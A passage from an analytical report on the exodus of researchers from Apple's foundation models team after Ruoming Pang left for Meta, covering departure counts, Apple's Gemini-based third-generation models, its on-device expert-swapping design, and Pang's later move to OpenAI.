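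Developers can also let the model call functions in their app, for instance to look up real restaurants. They can train their own adapters for more specialised jobs, but must train new ones each time Apple updates the model. Apple recommends the model for tasks such as summarising and extracting information, and warns that it is not "a chatbot for general world knowledge".

*Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* argues that the framework gives Apple a big advantage whatever the model's ranking. Good models are large and phones have little memory, so few developers can ship one inside an app. If the operating system already includes a model, developers have a strong reason to use it even when a better one exists. This argument is good for small tasks but weaker for tasks the small model can't do well, because an app with an internet connection can send those to another company's servers.

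### Were Apple's models weak?

By mid-2025 many people were confusing Apple's models with its products, and its on-device model with its server model, when they concluded that it had fallen behind in AI. Their opinion came largely from Apple's long delay in improving Siri.

The on-device model performed well for its size. It beat or matched most models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and few companies had to fit theirs into so little memory. Qwen-3-4B scored higher on the benchmarks, but it had a third more parameters, which is a real advantage when the whole model has to fit on a phone. Apple's model could summarise a message, but it was no substitute for a large model and was never meant to answer difficult questions about the world.

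The case against the server model is much stronger. It did worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Apple compared it only with versions of rival models that answer without a long reasoning stage, which left out the best models of July 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. Apple needed a model cheap enough to serve a huge number of users for free on its own chips, which explains why it chose a smaller one. But Scout, which is similar in size, still did better on the benchmarks.

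Apple's 2025 models seem to have left plenty of room for improvement. In June 2026 Apple reported that graders preferred the new server model on 64.7 percent of prompts and the 2025 one on 8.7 percent. The margin was smaller for the basic on-device model, at 45.6 to 23.3 percent. The new server model kept the parallel tracks from Pang's time, so Apple evidently still thought the design was sound.

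Meta therefore had little reason to hire Pang for the quality of Apple's largest model, since Meta's own Scout scored higher. The reports are better evidence of his ability to run a large training effort and get more out of limited memory and computing power. Meta had far more computing power than Apple's team, so it was unclear how much of that skill would carry over.

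## Counting the departures from Apple's models team

Between January 2025 and January 2026, reporters named 15 people, including Pang, who had left the AFM team or were about to. Seven of them went to Meta. Fortune wrongly said that Pang took 100 engineers with him. The 15 made up about 15 percent of a team of roughly 100, but Apple lost the head of the team and the leaders of both main stages of training.

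### Who left and where they went

The names up to August 2025 come from a Financial Times article and from Bloomberg stories such as the one in The Star's *Apple loses fourth AI Researcher in a month to Meta’s superintelligence team* (2025). 9to5Mac's *Apple’s AI exodus continues with four new deflections* repeats the next three names from Bloomberg, and Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) gives the last four.

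| When they left | Who | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Between January and early August 2025 | Brandon McKinzie | OpenAI |
| | Dian Ang Yap | OpenAI |
| Late June 2025 | Tom Gunter | Meta (MSL) |
| July 2025 | Ruoming Pang | Meta (MSL) |
| | Mark Lee | Meta (MSL) |
| | Floris Weers | A start-up |
| | Bowen Zhang | Meta (MSL) |
| By early August 2025 | Shuang Ma | Meta |
| Around the end of August 2025 | John Peebles | OpenAI |
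| | Nan Du | OpenAI |
| | Zhao Meng | Anthropic |
| Shortly before 30 January 2026 | Yinfei Yang | His or her own start-up |
| | Haoxuan You | Meta (MSL) |
| | Bailin Wang | Meta (recommendations) |
| | Zirui Wang | Google DeepMind |

Gunter left before Pang did, resigning in the week before 30 June after eight years at Apple, according to MacTech's *Tom Gunter, one of Apple's senior large language model researchers, has left* (2025). His move to MSL became public on 17 July, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's AI brain drain continues as fourth researcher goes to Meta*. Lee had been Pang's first hire at Apple. MacRumors' *Meta Poaches Two More Apple AI Executives* calls Gunter and Lee executives, but they were engineers who had worked under Pang.

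Meta confirmed Pang's move, but Bloomberg's reports on Zhang and on the last seven people in the table rely on unnamed sources.

### Departures from other Apple teams

Many running totals mix the AFM team with the rest of Apple's AI staff. For example, MacTech's *The exodus from Apple's artificial intelligence team continues* (2025) counted seven people Meta had hired. Only Pang, Gunter, Lee and Bowen Zhang were known members of the AFM team. The other three were Frank Chu and Jian Zhang, who worked in other groups, and Yun Zhu, whose group the article does not give. The count left out Shuang Ma, whom the Financial Times had already named.

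The best-known departures from other groups were these:

| Who | Work at Apple | Where they went | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Chu | Cloud infrastructure, training and search | Meta | August 2025 |
| Jian Zhang | Robotics research | Meta Robotics Studio | September 2025 |
| Ke Yang | AI web search for Siri | Meta | October 2025 |
| Stuart Bowers | Siri | Google DeepMind | January 2026 |

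Some of these people were more senior than most of the engineers who left the AFM team. Ke Yang had become head of the Answers, Knowledge and Information group only weeks before leaving, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025). The group was central to Apple's plans for Siri, but it did not build the AFM models. Jian Zhang's move is better documented than most because Meta confirmed it to be true, according to The Japan Times.

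The same distinction applies to two stories from late 2026, neither of which is evidence of further losses from the AFM team. AppleInsider's *Siri AI chief may step down as more Apple departures are rumored* (2026) reports that Mike Rockwell was considering leaving at least his job as head of Siri. Apple also laid off Siri staff that autumn, but they reportedly worked on older infrastructure (Levytam, *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*, 2026).

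### What the counts include

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Apple had lost "around a dozen" AI staff to rivals since the start of the year. That figure covers seven months and all of Apple's AI staff, though some people have since treated it as a measure of what followed Pang's exit. The article names nine people, including Pang. Gunter left before him, and the Canadian start-up Cohere hired Liutong Zhou in June. McKinzie and Yap went to OpenAI "in recent months", so they may also have left before Pang. Zhou is not in the table above because the article calls him a machine learning scientist without placing him in the AFM team.

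Bloomberg's count from early September is more useful because it covers only the AFM team. Bloomberg reported that the team had lost "roughly 10 members, including its chief, in recent weeks", as quoted by 9to5Mac. The table has nine names from late June to early September, which is close to Bloomberg's figure.

Bloomberg's last total, from January 2026, is broader still. Apple had lost "well over a dozen AI researchers" in six months, according to the full text in The Star's *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures*. Only seven people in the table clearly left the AFM team in that period, so the total must include other groups or people Bloomberg did not name.

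The size of the team is uncertain too. Bloomberg first put it at roughly 100 people and three weeks later at "several dozen", while the Financial Times reported a "core" team of 50 to 60. Fifteen departures would be 25 to 30 percent of that core team. But the reporters may have defined the team differently, and some of the 15 may not have belonged to the core, so the 15 percent figure is safer for the team as a whole.

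The losses were heavier among the people who built the first AFM models. The 2024 technical report by Gunter and colleagues lists 37 names, probably the main contributors, before a second alphabetical list. Nine of the 37, or 24 percent, are in the table of departures. They include Pang and the two training leads, Gunter and Zirui Wang, all among the first four authors. This comparison has its own bias, because reporters are more likely to notice when a prominent author leaves.

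Less prominent people can leave without news coverage. These reports do not name Kelvin Zou or Hanzhi Zhou, the two core AXLearn authors who had left Apple by December 2025. The number of departures is therefore probably higher than 15, though it is unclear how many of the unreported ones were from the AFM team.

Hires are even harder to count. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI team is bigger than reported, strategy reinforced with latest restructure* names three former Google researchers who work with Chen: Li Xiao, Christopher Fifty and Jun Xu. It does not give their start dates, so it is unclear whether they replaced people who left. The site also found the names of nearly 200 Apple employees on just four of the 96 pages of Apple's list of research papers. This shows that Apple has many AI researchers, but most may never have worked on the AFM models.

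There is also no good figure for ordinary turnover. In August, AppleInsider's *Apple's bid to close the AI gap could be hampered* said it was unclear whether the departures exceeded Silicon Valley's normal rate. By January, AppleInsider was calling Apple's losses about average for the area, but it gave no rate for Apple or anyone else. If a team of 100 normally lost 10 people a year, it would lose about 11 in 13 months, only four fewer than the 15 whom reporters named. The number of departures alone therefore does not prove that something unusual happened. The departures of the team's overall lead and both training leads within about seven months are much harder to dismiss as routine.

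### Zhifeng Chen and the new structure

Zhifeng Chen, who took over from Pang, had worked with him at Google. KrASIA reports that the two led the development of Lingvo with Yonghui Wu.

Most of the engineers had reported directly to Pang, but Apple planned to add a layer of managers under Chen. Gurman named Chong Wang, Zirui Wang, Chung-Cheng Chiu and Guoli Yin as candidates. The 2024 report lists all four among its first 37 authors, so Apple was looking for managers among the people who had built the models. This structure should make a team less dependent on its leader, but it also makes the managers harder to replace, and Zirui Wang left within seven months.

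Chen's managers also changed. On 1 December 2025, Apple announced that John Giannandrea would retire and that Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, had joined as vice president of AI. According to Apple (2025), Subramanya reported to Craig Federighi and took charge of the AFM models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. Daphne Luong, who had managed both Pang and Chen, stayed at Apple without operational responsibilities.

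This moved the AFM team into Federighi's software organisation, alongside the people who decided which models Siri would use. Chen still ran the team in January 2026 and reported to Subramanya, according to The Star. No outlet appears to have reported a successor since.

### Apple's efforts to keep its engineers

Apple raised the AFM team's pay slightly in July 2025. The Star reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, people got raises whether or not they had threatened to leave, and their pay was still far below what rivals offered. A small raise could help keep someone who was undecided, but it could do little to keep an engineer whose outside offer was several times larger.

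Executives also tried to reassure the team, some of whom were already interviewing elsewhere. They told engineers that their work remained important and that Apple was committed to developing models itself, much as it designs its own chips. The engineers had good reason to doubt this, because Apple was considering outside models for Siri at the time.

Apple had responded more forcefully a few weeks earlier to possible departures from the team behind MLX, its open-source machine learning software for Apple chips. AppleInsider's *Apple faces AI talent turmoil as senior Siri researcher departs* says Apple nearly lost the team, and MacTech reports that the company made counteroffers after the engineers threatened to quit. The size of those offers is unknown, but they seem to have persuaded the engineers to stay.

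Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple rocked by executive departures, with chip chief at risk of leaving* that by December Tim Cook was trying to prevent further exits across the company by offering important staff stronger pay packages. It is unclear whether anyone on the AFM team received one. Four more AFM researchers had left by the end of January. Others may have stayed because of the money, but a list of departures cannot show how many did.

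### Why they left

Five of the six people (counting Shuang Ma) who left between late June and early August 2025 went to Meta. Only two of the seven who left after that did, and one of them went to work on Meta's recommendation systems rather than at MSL.

The early departures fit the idea that people followed Pang. Lee, who had worked for him longest, and Gunter both joined Meta within days of the news about Pang. But Gunter had already resigned, so Pang's departure cannot simply have caused his. They may have been talking to Meta at the same time, and Meta may have wanted to hire several people who already worked well together.

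Meta's pay explains the same pattern equally well. A large offer could have persuaded Lee to join Meta even if Pang had stayed at Apple, and none of these reports quotes Lee or the others on their reasons. Meta had introduced a hiring freeze by the time its share dropped, and although it made exceptions for some Apple staff, the freeze may have kept others out. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that Pang or the money had become less attractive.

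Neither explanation fits the people who chose other employers. Peebles and Du went to OpenAI about five months before Pang moved there from Meta. Meng went to Anthropic, and Weers and Yang chose start-ups. Their reasons for leaving Apple had little to do with joining Pang, although a rival's pay could still have been one of them.

Bloomberg reported in July that Apple's interest in outside models had created uncertainty, which hurt morale and contributed to the departures. In January, after Apple had chosen Google's models for Siri, Bloomberg attributed "many exits" to the decision to outsource. The timing fits this explanation, since people kept leaving long after Pang had gone. Zirui Wang's move is especially suggestive because he joined Google DeepMind while it was helping Apple build the models for the new Siri. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and did not say which departures it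 meant.

Before Pang left, the engineers were also unhappy that Federighi was reluctant to let them show their work. Two people told The Information that the team had wanted to release several models as open-source software earlier in 2025, and that Federighi objected that other companies already offered plenty of open models. Apple let the team publish technical reports but not release the models for outsiders to test and improve, which gave researchers who wanted recognition a reason to look for other jobs.

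Demand for such people was high everywhere. Aaron Sines, a recruiter at the firm Razoroo, told the Financial Times that perhaps one or two thousand people in the world had real experience of developing foundation models. He also said AI researchers' interest in changing jobs had surged after news of Pang's pay. Recruiters profit when people change jobs, so his talk of a "crisis of confidence" at Apple deserves some scepticism. Apple was not the only target. The newspaper had found that Microsoft hired more than 20 AI employees from Google DeepMind, and most of MSL's first recruits came from OpenAI.

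Meta's recruiting, whether through Pang, its pay or both, best explains the cluster of exits in July. People who left later went to a wider range of employers, which points to both low morale at Apple and strong demand elsewhere. Separating those two causes would require turnover rates for comparable teams at other companies. If those teams lost people just as quickly, Apple's plans for outside models would matter less than Bloomberg's sources suggested.

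## Apple's statements and products after Pang left

Six months after the news of Pang's move, Apple announced that it would base its next AFM models on Google's Gemini. It had tested outside models, including Gemini, before he left, so his departure was probably not the main cause. Apple also kept designing its own models. In September 2026, it released the new Siri, more than two years after announcing it.

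### Siri's delay and the search for outside models

In June 2024, Apple promised a Siri that would understand a user's personal context and take actions inside apps. Such an assistant could, for instance, find an address in an old email and send it to a friend. Apple postponed this version of Siri in March 2025, according to Engadget's *Apple may power Siri with Anthropic or OpenAI models amid AI struggles*.

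On 30 June 2025, a week before he broke the news about Pang, Gurman reported that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to lead the Siri project and had put Federighi and Rockwell in charge. He also reported in the same story that Apple was considering models from Anthropic or OpenAI for Siri. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) cites unnamed people familiar with the private discussions, who said Apple had asked both companies to train versions of their models that it could test on its own cloud infrastructure.

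Neowin's *Siri may soon rely on OpenAI or Anthropic* reports that Rockwell started evaluating outside models as soon as he took over Siri, while Giannandrea wanted Apple to develop everything itself. Apple tested Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Claude did best, according to The Decoder. After several rounds of tests, Apple concluded that Anthropic's technology suited Siri better than anything Apple had built. Apple sent Adrian Perica, its vice president of corporate development, to negotiate with Anthropic, but they could not agree on a price. Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, rising sharply each year, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025).

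Apple had not made a final decision and was still developing a competing project called LLM Siri, which used the AFM models. The talks had nevertheless upset the AFM team. Some members felt that Apple was making them scapegoats for its slow progress in AI. Others saw the talks as a sign that Apple lacked confidence in their work, and thought about leaving for Meta or OpenAI.

These articles all summarise Gurman's story, so they count as one piece of evidence. The story is unusually good evidence of the order of events because Gurman published it before Pang's move became public. His sources were describing a search already under way, not explaining a departure with hindsight.

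When Federighi, Apple's software chief, rejected Pang's request to open-source some of the models, he acknowledged that a release would show them underperforming certain models from Alibaba and Google, separate sources told The Information. He was more worried that people would think Apple had compromised too much to make the models run on iPhones. If this account is right, Federighi knew that they trailed some rivals while Pang was still in charge of them.

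### Giannandrea's retirement and Subramanya's arrival

In December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea, who had led its machine learning work since 2018, was stepping down and would stay as an adviser until he retired in spring 2026. AppleInsider noted that the announcement followed months of reorganisation and speculation about his future. His organisation was responsible for the AFM models, machine learning research, search and AI infrastructure. Apple gave part of it to Subramanya and divided the rest between Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services.

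Apple praised Giannandrea in its announcement and gave no reason for his retirement. It alluded to the delay to Siri only by crediting Federighi with overseeing the work on "a more personalized Siri" for 2026. Cook's reported loss of confidence in Giannandrea explains more, though it comes from unnamed sources. Giannandrea had also been the main opponent of using outside models, and he had lost control of Siri before Pang left, so opinion inside Apple had already shifted against in-house development.

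Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where his last role was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, and then became a corporate vice president of AI at Microsoft. Apple announced its agreement with Google six weeks after announcing his appointment. Neither company has said that he was involved in the agreement, and Apple had tested Gemini at least five months before he arrived. His background would still have been useful for working with Google's models.

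### What "based on Gemini" meant

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement, which Google (2026) published. They wrote that the next AFM models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", and that Apple had concluded after "careful evaluation" that Google offered "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. In the statement, they did not give a price or explain what "based on" meant.

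The phrase could have described running Gemini itself under another name, starting with Gemini's parameters and training them further, or training Apple's own models partly on text that Gemini produced. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, presented the announcement as a sign of Apple's "retreat from building proprietary AI software and infrastructure".

In its developers' conference keynote on 8 June, Apple described a "deep" collaboration with Google that used the technologies behind the Gemini family, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*. But Federighi told journalists afterwards that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. He said Apple used none of the models that Google supplies to its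 customers and none of the Gemini app's code, and did not use Google Search as the basis of Siri's knowledge.

Subramanya then said Apple had trained four of its five new models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", a technique known as distillation.

The January and June statements are compatible. In June, Federighi denied that Apple had put Google's products inside Siri, which the companies had not claimed in their January statement. His "none" does not cover Gemini's influence on how Apple's models learned, which Subramanya confirmed at the same event. The wording also suited the companies' aims, since they wanted to present Gemini as the best technology available in January, while Apple wanted to reassure people about privacy in June.

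It is unclear whether Apple started training the models with random parameters or with parameters from Google. In its technical post, Apple calls all five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and never mentions Gemini. It says that they "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but not who made that foundation. It also says that it had greatly expanded pre-training on Google's latest TPUs. "Based on Gemini" would be more literally true if Apple started with Google's parameters. If it started with random ones, Google contributed Gemini's outputs, computing power and perhaps advice.

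In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, the engineer Simon (2026) found a further clue by testing Apple's larger on-device model on a Mac. He worked out that its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Google's open model Gemma 3, which uses the tokenizer from Gemini 2.0. A shared vocabulary makes it possible to distil from the teacher's full set of probabilities, because each of the student's tokens corresponds to one of the teacher's. With different vocabularies, Apple would have had to use finished text or convert between the two vocabularies. However, Google publishes Gemma's tokenizer for anyone to use, so the match does not prove that Apple also used Google's parameters.

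Less is known about the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, than about the other four. Subramanya said its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models" but did not say how Apple had trained it. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, another DeepLearning.AI article, says Apple distilled all five models from Gemini, which goes further than his remarks. It also quotes him as calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", but those words appear to be MacRumors' own interpretation, which is reasonable for the four models Subramanya was discussing.

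### The five new models

The third generation has two models that run on Apple's devices and three that run on servers:

| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Successor to the on-device model with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | Siri's new voices, dictation and other tasks with text, images and sound |
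| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most requests that need a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images, including Genmoji |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software |

Much of what makes the new Siri useful lies outside the AFM models. Apple's System Orchestrator software decides which model should handle a request, based on how hard the request is and how much personal information it needs. If someone asks Siri to send a friend the restaurant address from yesterday's email, the orchestrator can find the email through an index of the user's personal content and send the address through actions that apps make available. For questions about current events, it uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, which Federighi said the company had been building for several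 years.

With AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, which had used only Apple's chips, to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple Intelligence therefore still ran on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, as the January statement had promised. To protect users' data there, Apple relies on an Nvidia technology that stops outsiders from reading what the GPUs are processing. Apple also keeps certain cryptographic keys in a separate virtual machine with no outside inputs, according to 9to5Mac. Apple says outside researchers can verify that nobody stores or reads the data.

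Apple tested the new models mostly against its own earlier products. For questions about images, its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud in 37.8 percent of comparisons and the 2025 server model in 9.6 percent, and had no preference in the rest. The improvement was much larger for text. In dictation, graders preferred AFM 3 Core Advanced to the old system by 44.7 to 17.6 percent. They rated AFM 3 Core Advanced's voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Siri's previous voice. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved satisfaction with text answers by about 10 percent over AFM 3 Cloud.

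These results show that Apple's models improved a lot in a year, but Apple did not test any of them against a competitor's model. The results also cannot show how much of the improvement came from Gemini, because Apple expanded pre-training and reinforcement learning at the same time and did not publish results for a version trained without Gemini's outputs.

### How a model with 20 billion parameters fits on a phone

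AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, almost seven times as many as the on-device model from Pang's time at Apple. At 2 bits each, the parameters take up 5 gigabytes, which is too much to keep permanently in the working memory of a phone with 12 gigabytes in total.

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model doesn't solve this problem, because it chooses new experts for every token and so needs all its experts in working memory. A phone has far more flash storage, where it keeps photos and apps, than working memory, but reading from flash is too slow to fetch new experts for each token.

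Apple's solution is to change experts less often:

1. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage.
2. When a request arrives, a small part of the model reads it and selects a set of experts.
3. The phone copies those experts into working memory and combines them with "shared experts", which are always active. The result works like an ordinary small model.
4. As the model writes its answer, it periodically selects experts again. Simon's measurements suggest that this happens about every 32 tokens.

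As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model uses 3 billion parameters at a time and replaces half of them each time it changes experts. At 2 bits each, those 1.5 billion parameters take up 375 megabytes, which a phone reading 3 gigabytes a second from flash would load in an eighth of a second. A phone that could otherwise write 30 tokens a second would slow to about 6 if it changed experts for every token, but only to about 27 if it changed them every 32 tokens. The real delay would probably be shorter, because some experts would be needed again and could stay in memory.

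Apple also varies the number of active parameters by task, using 1 billion for voices and dictation and up to 4 billion for other tasks. A likely disadvantage of the design is that it can't match experts to each token as closely as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model can, because it uses the same experts for a whole stretch of text.

Simon's tests on a MacBook Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory suggest that the method works. The experts occupied a 4.95-gigabyte file, consistent with roughly 2 bits per parameter. Shortly after a long request, Apple's model and its safety models used 2.0 gibibytes of working memory (a gibibyte is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte). An open model of similar size, built in the usual way, used about 15 gibibytes. On 20 mathematics problems, Apple's model needed about a third as much energy as the best open alternative he ran, but it gave the worst answers of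 the four models he compared.

A test of twenty problems on one computer is too small to give a reliable ranking. The result is still believable, because Apple advises developers in its guide to avoid using the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. Simon also found that Apple no longer lets developers train their own adapters, although it still uses adapters for its own features. Developers who need a stronger model can now connect Claude or Gemini through the Foundation Models framework.

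The method predates the agreement with Google. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, it builds on Instruction-Following Pruning, a technique Apple's researchers described in a January 2025 paper. Pang was still running the AFM team then. AFM 3 Cloud also builds on the parallel tracks that the team introduced under him. Apple evidently still had engineers who could develop these designs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it gave up making its own models.

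### The new Siri in late 2026

Apple released the new assistant, now called Siri AI, with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026. The journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on it, and *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) covered his test that week. The headline gives an idea of Siri's range but not of how it compares with other assistants.

Early testers liked how well Siri worked with the rest of the phone. After using a test version for 48 hours, Bhutani called it imperfect but "off to a solid start" (*I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, 2026). In July, MacStories found it "dramatically better" at common requests. For example, it could set several timers from one command and was very good at reading out and summarising notifications. Smith, writing for Engadget, was less enthusiastic and found it "practical but plain" (*iOS 27 preview*, 2026).

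Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* praised Siri's grasp of context but called it a "massive handicap" that Siri could carry out tasks only in Apple's own apps. This limit may have applied only to the test version. When iOS 27 came out, Viticci (2026) wrote in *iOS and iPadOS 27* that Siri could also find information and take actions in other companies' apps.

Viticci thought that no rival could match this access to apps and personal information, but he considered the models "subpar". He could not see Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything harder than a simple factual question. He also described Apple's models as "vastly behind" the leading ones on benchmarks, though he linked to a Reddit post as evidence. He uses AI agents in his daily work, so he probably asks more of an assistant than most iPhone owners do. Even so, the reviews agree enough to conclude that the new Siri is much better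 than the old one and that its main strength is its access to the phone, not the quality of its models.

In June Apple promised a technical report with benchmark results "later this summer", but it did not appear to have published one by early December. Simon wrote in late October that Apple had not published a model card, the standard page describing a model, for AFM 3 Core Advanced. The outside tests by Dittmar and colleagues covered an earlier server model, so it is unclear how far Apple's third-generation models still trail the best models from other companies.

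Siri AI was also not available everywhere. In June Apple planned to leave it off iPhones and iPads in the European Union at launch because of a dispute with the EU, according to All Things How's *iOS Roundup*, a fairly weak source. In China, Apple began testing some Apple Intelligence features in November with a trial version of iOS 27.3. The server models are expensive to run, and Apple has set daily limits on some features and says it will charge for extra use.

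### Did Pang's exit push Apple to Google?

The first evidence for the claim is the order of events. In June 2025 Apple was still developing a version of Siri based on its own models. It then lost Pang and several of his senior engineers, and by January 2026 it had an agreement with Google. When Pang left, Tom's Guide's *'Earthquake inside Apple'* reported fears that without him, Apple's own AI work could stagnate or come to depend too much on outside partners.

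The agreement was also broader than what Apple had been considering before Pang left. According to Gurman's June 2025 report, Apple was looking for an outside model to run Siri. By January it wanted Google's help with the AFM models themselves, which also power many other features. Losing much of the models team's leadership would have given Apple more reason to seek that kind of help. This is the best argument that Pang's exit made a difference, but it is weakened by the fact that the final arrangement relied less on outsiders in one respect. It left Apple's engineers to build the models, while the June plan would have replaced Apple's own model in Siri with an outside one.

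The evidence against the claim is stronger. Rockwell was testing outside models before Pang left, and Apple had already judged Anthropic's to be better for Siri than its own. Siri was late, Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea, and Federighi knew that the AFM models trailed some of their rivals. Apple would have had enough reason to consider outside models even if Pang had stayed. He was in charge of the models that did worse in those tests, so keeping him would not have solved the problem quickly.

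Pang's exit also does not explain why Apple chose Google. Claude had done best in the early tests, but Anthropic wanted more money than Apple was willing to pay. OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply the models because it was planning its own devices with Jony Ive, the iPhone's original lead designer, according to a Financial Times report that *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites. Google had long been Apple's partner in search, and Apple had trained its models on Google's chips for years.

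Apple's talks about using outside models may instead have contributed to Pang's departure. Gurman later reported, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that the talks had already hurt morale among some of the team. As head of a team whose models might lose their most important use, Pang had an obvious reason to listen to other offers. But the reports describe the team's mood, not Pang's own thinking, and Meta's offer could have been enough by itself. It is also possible that neither event caused the other, and that Apple's weak position in AI both led its executives to look for outside models and made it easier for Meta to recruit its engineers.

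Apple would probably have bought outside help even if Pang had stayed. Losing him and his colleagues may have made the company more willing to accept Google's help with all its models, not just Siri, but this is a guess based on the timing.

Several kinds of evidence, mostly in Apple's files, could separate these explanations:

- **Test results for LLM Siri, with dates.** If Apple's own version was catching up before July 2025 and fell behind afterwards, the departures probably mattered. If it was never close, Apple would probably have gone outside anyway.
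- **Early drafts of the Google agreement.** A draft from before July that already covered all the AFM models would rule out Pang's exit as the reason for the wider deal.
- **The team's training schedule.** Cancelled or late training runs would support the claim if Apple's records blamed them on missing staff, but not if they blamed a shortage of chips or poor results.
- **The start of Pang's talks with Meta.** If he first spoke to Meta before he knew that Apple was testing outside models, those tests could not have prompted him to look for another job, though they could still have affected his decision to leave.

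## Pang's seven months at Meta and his move to OpenAI

Pang ran AI infrastructure for MSL until mid-February 2026, when he left for OpenAI. The lab released its first model about seven weeks later, and by September its best model was third in the world in one independent ranking. Nothing public shows how much Pang's work contributed to that.

### What he did at Meta

Pang oversaw AI infrastructure for MSL, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. The job was narrower than his role at Apple, where he was in charge of both the models and the software that trained them, but it suited him because he had spent most of his career building systems for other engineers to use. Observer reports that TBD Lab, a smaller and more secretive unit inside MSL, was responsible for building the next foundation models.

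AI infrastructure is roughly everything between the chips and the researchers. OpenAI's job advert *Technical Lead Manager* describes one part of it. The manager would lead the engineers who keep training jobs supplied with "the right data at the right time" and who move a model's parameters and other training state across large clusters of chips. This was not Pang's post, but every lab that trains large models has the same problems.

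Reinforcement learning makes them harder, because the chips that generate answers repeatedly need fresh copies of the parameters. A copy of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, and a slow network could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. A head of infrastructure also has to worry about how quickly a job recovers when a chip breaks and how many chips each team gets.

It is much less clear what Pang changed at Meta. *RLAX* and *Parallel Track Transformers* list him as an author and came out after he joined Meta, but they describe work he did at Apple.

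### How OpenAI hired him

The Information reported on 25 February 2026, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, that OpenAI had hired Pang, so the hire is as certain as Meta's was the previous July. He had left Meta the week before, after OpenAI had recruited him "aggressively" for several months, according to Reuters. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Business Today wrote that he started at OpenAI that same week, so he seems to have gone straight from one job to the other.

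If OpenAI pursued Pang for several months, it must have started by about November, when he had been at Meta for about four months. The long pursuit is less well supported than the hire, because Reuters does not attribute it to the spokesperson. It also doesn't show when Pang became interested.

Before leaving, Pang reportedly told colleagues he was content at Meta and thought its infrastructure was sound. The remark appears in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*, which draws on The Information, so it is at least third-hand. Outlook Business made a careless error elsewhere in the article, giving Meta's investment in Scale AI as $29 billion, which was roughly the value of the whole company. The remark is still plausible, but a manager might say the same about his own work, or to colleagues he had not yet told about another offer, whether or not he believed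 it. If Pang meant it, he probably left for some reason other than a failing project.

His reasons are unknown, and so is his pay at OpenAI. Observer guesses that the package was "likely substantial" and cites a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly $1.5 million a year in salary and equity for OpenAI employees. At that rate, it would take more than a century to earn the $157.5 million in shares that the engineer in the earlier example loses by leaving after seven months. So either OpenAI offered Pang far more than its usual pay, or he had less to lose than the example assumes, or money was not the deciding factor. Nobody has reported what he kept of the Meta package. Outlook Business writes that the money depended on specific milestones but does not report which ones he had reached.

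Little has come out about his work since. CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026), published after April, lists him as technical staff without an official title, working on foundation models and superintelligence research. This is shaky evidence, because CRN calls him the former head of MSL, which was Wang's job, and its account of his new work closely follows a sentence in Observer's February article about what people expected him to do. The missing title means little, because CRN describes another prominent recruit, the software developer Peter Steinberger, in the same way.

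### Who else left, and who arrived

Observer called Pang's exit another setback for Zuckerberg's team and listed several others, but the people on that list had very different histories with Meta:

- **Yann LeCun**, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 after more than a decade. He publicly criticised Wang's lack of experience in AI research.
- **Bert Maher**, a software engineer, went to Anthropic after 12 years at Meta.
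- **Ethan Knight** joined MSL for only a few weeks before he moved to OpenAI in August 2025.
- **Avi Verma** was supposed to come from OpenAI but backed out, so he never left MSL at all.

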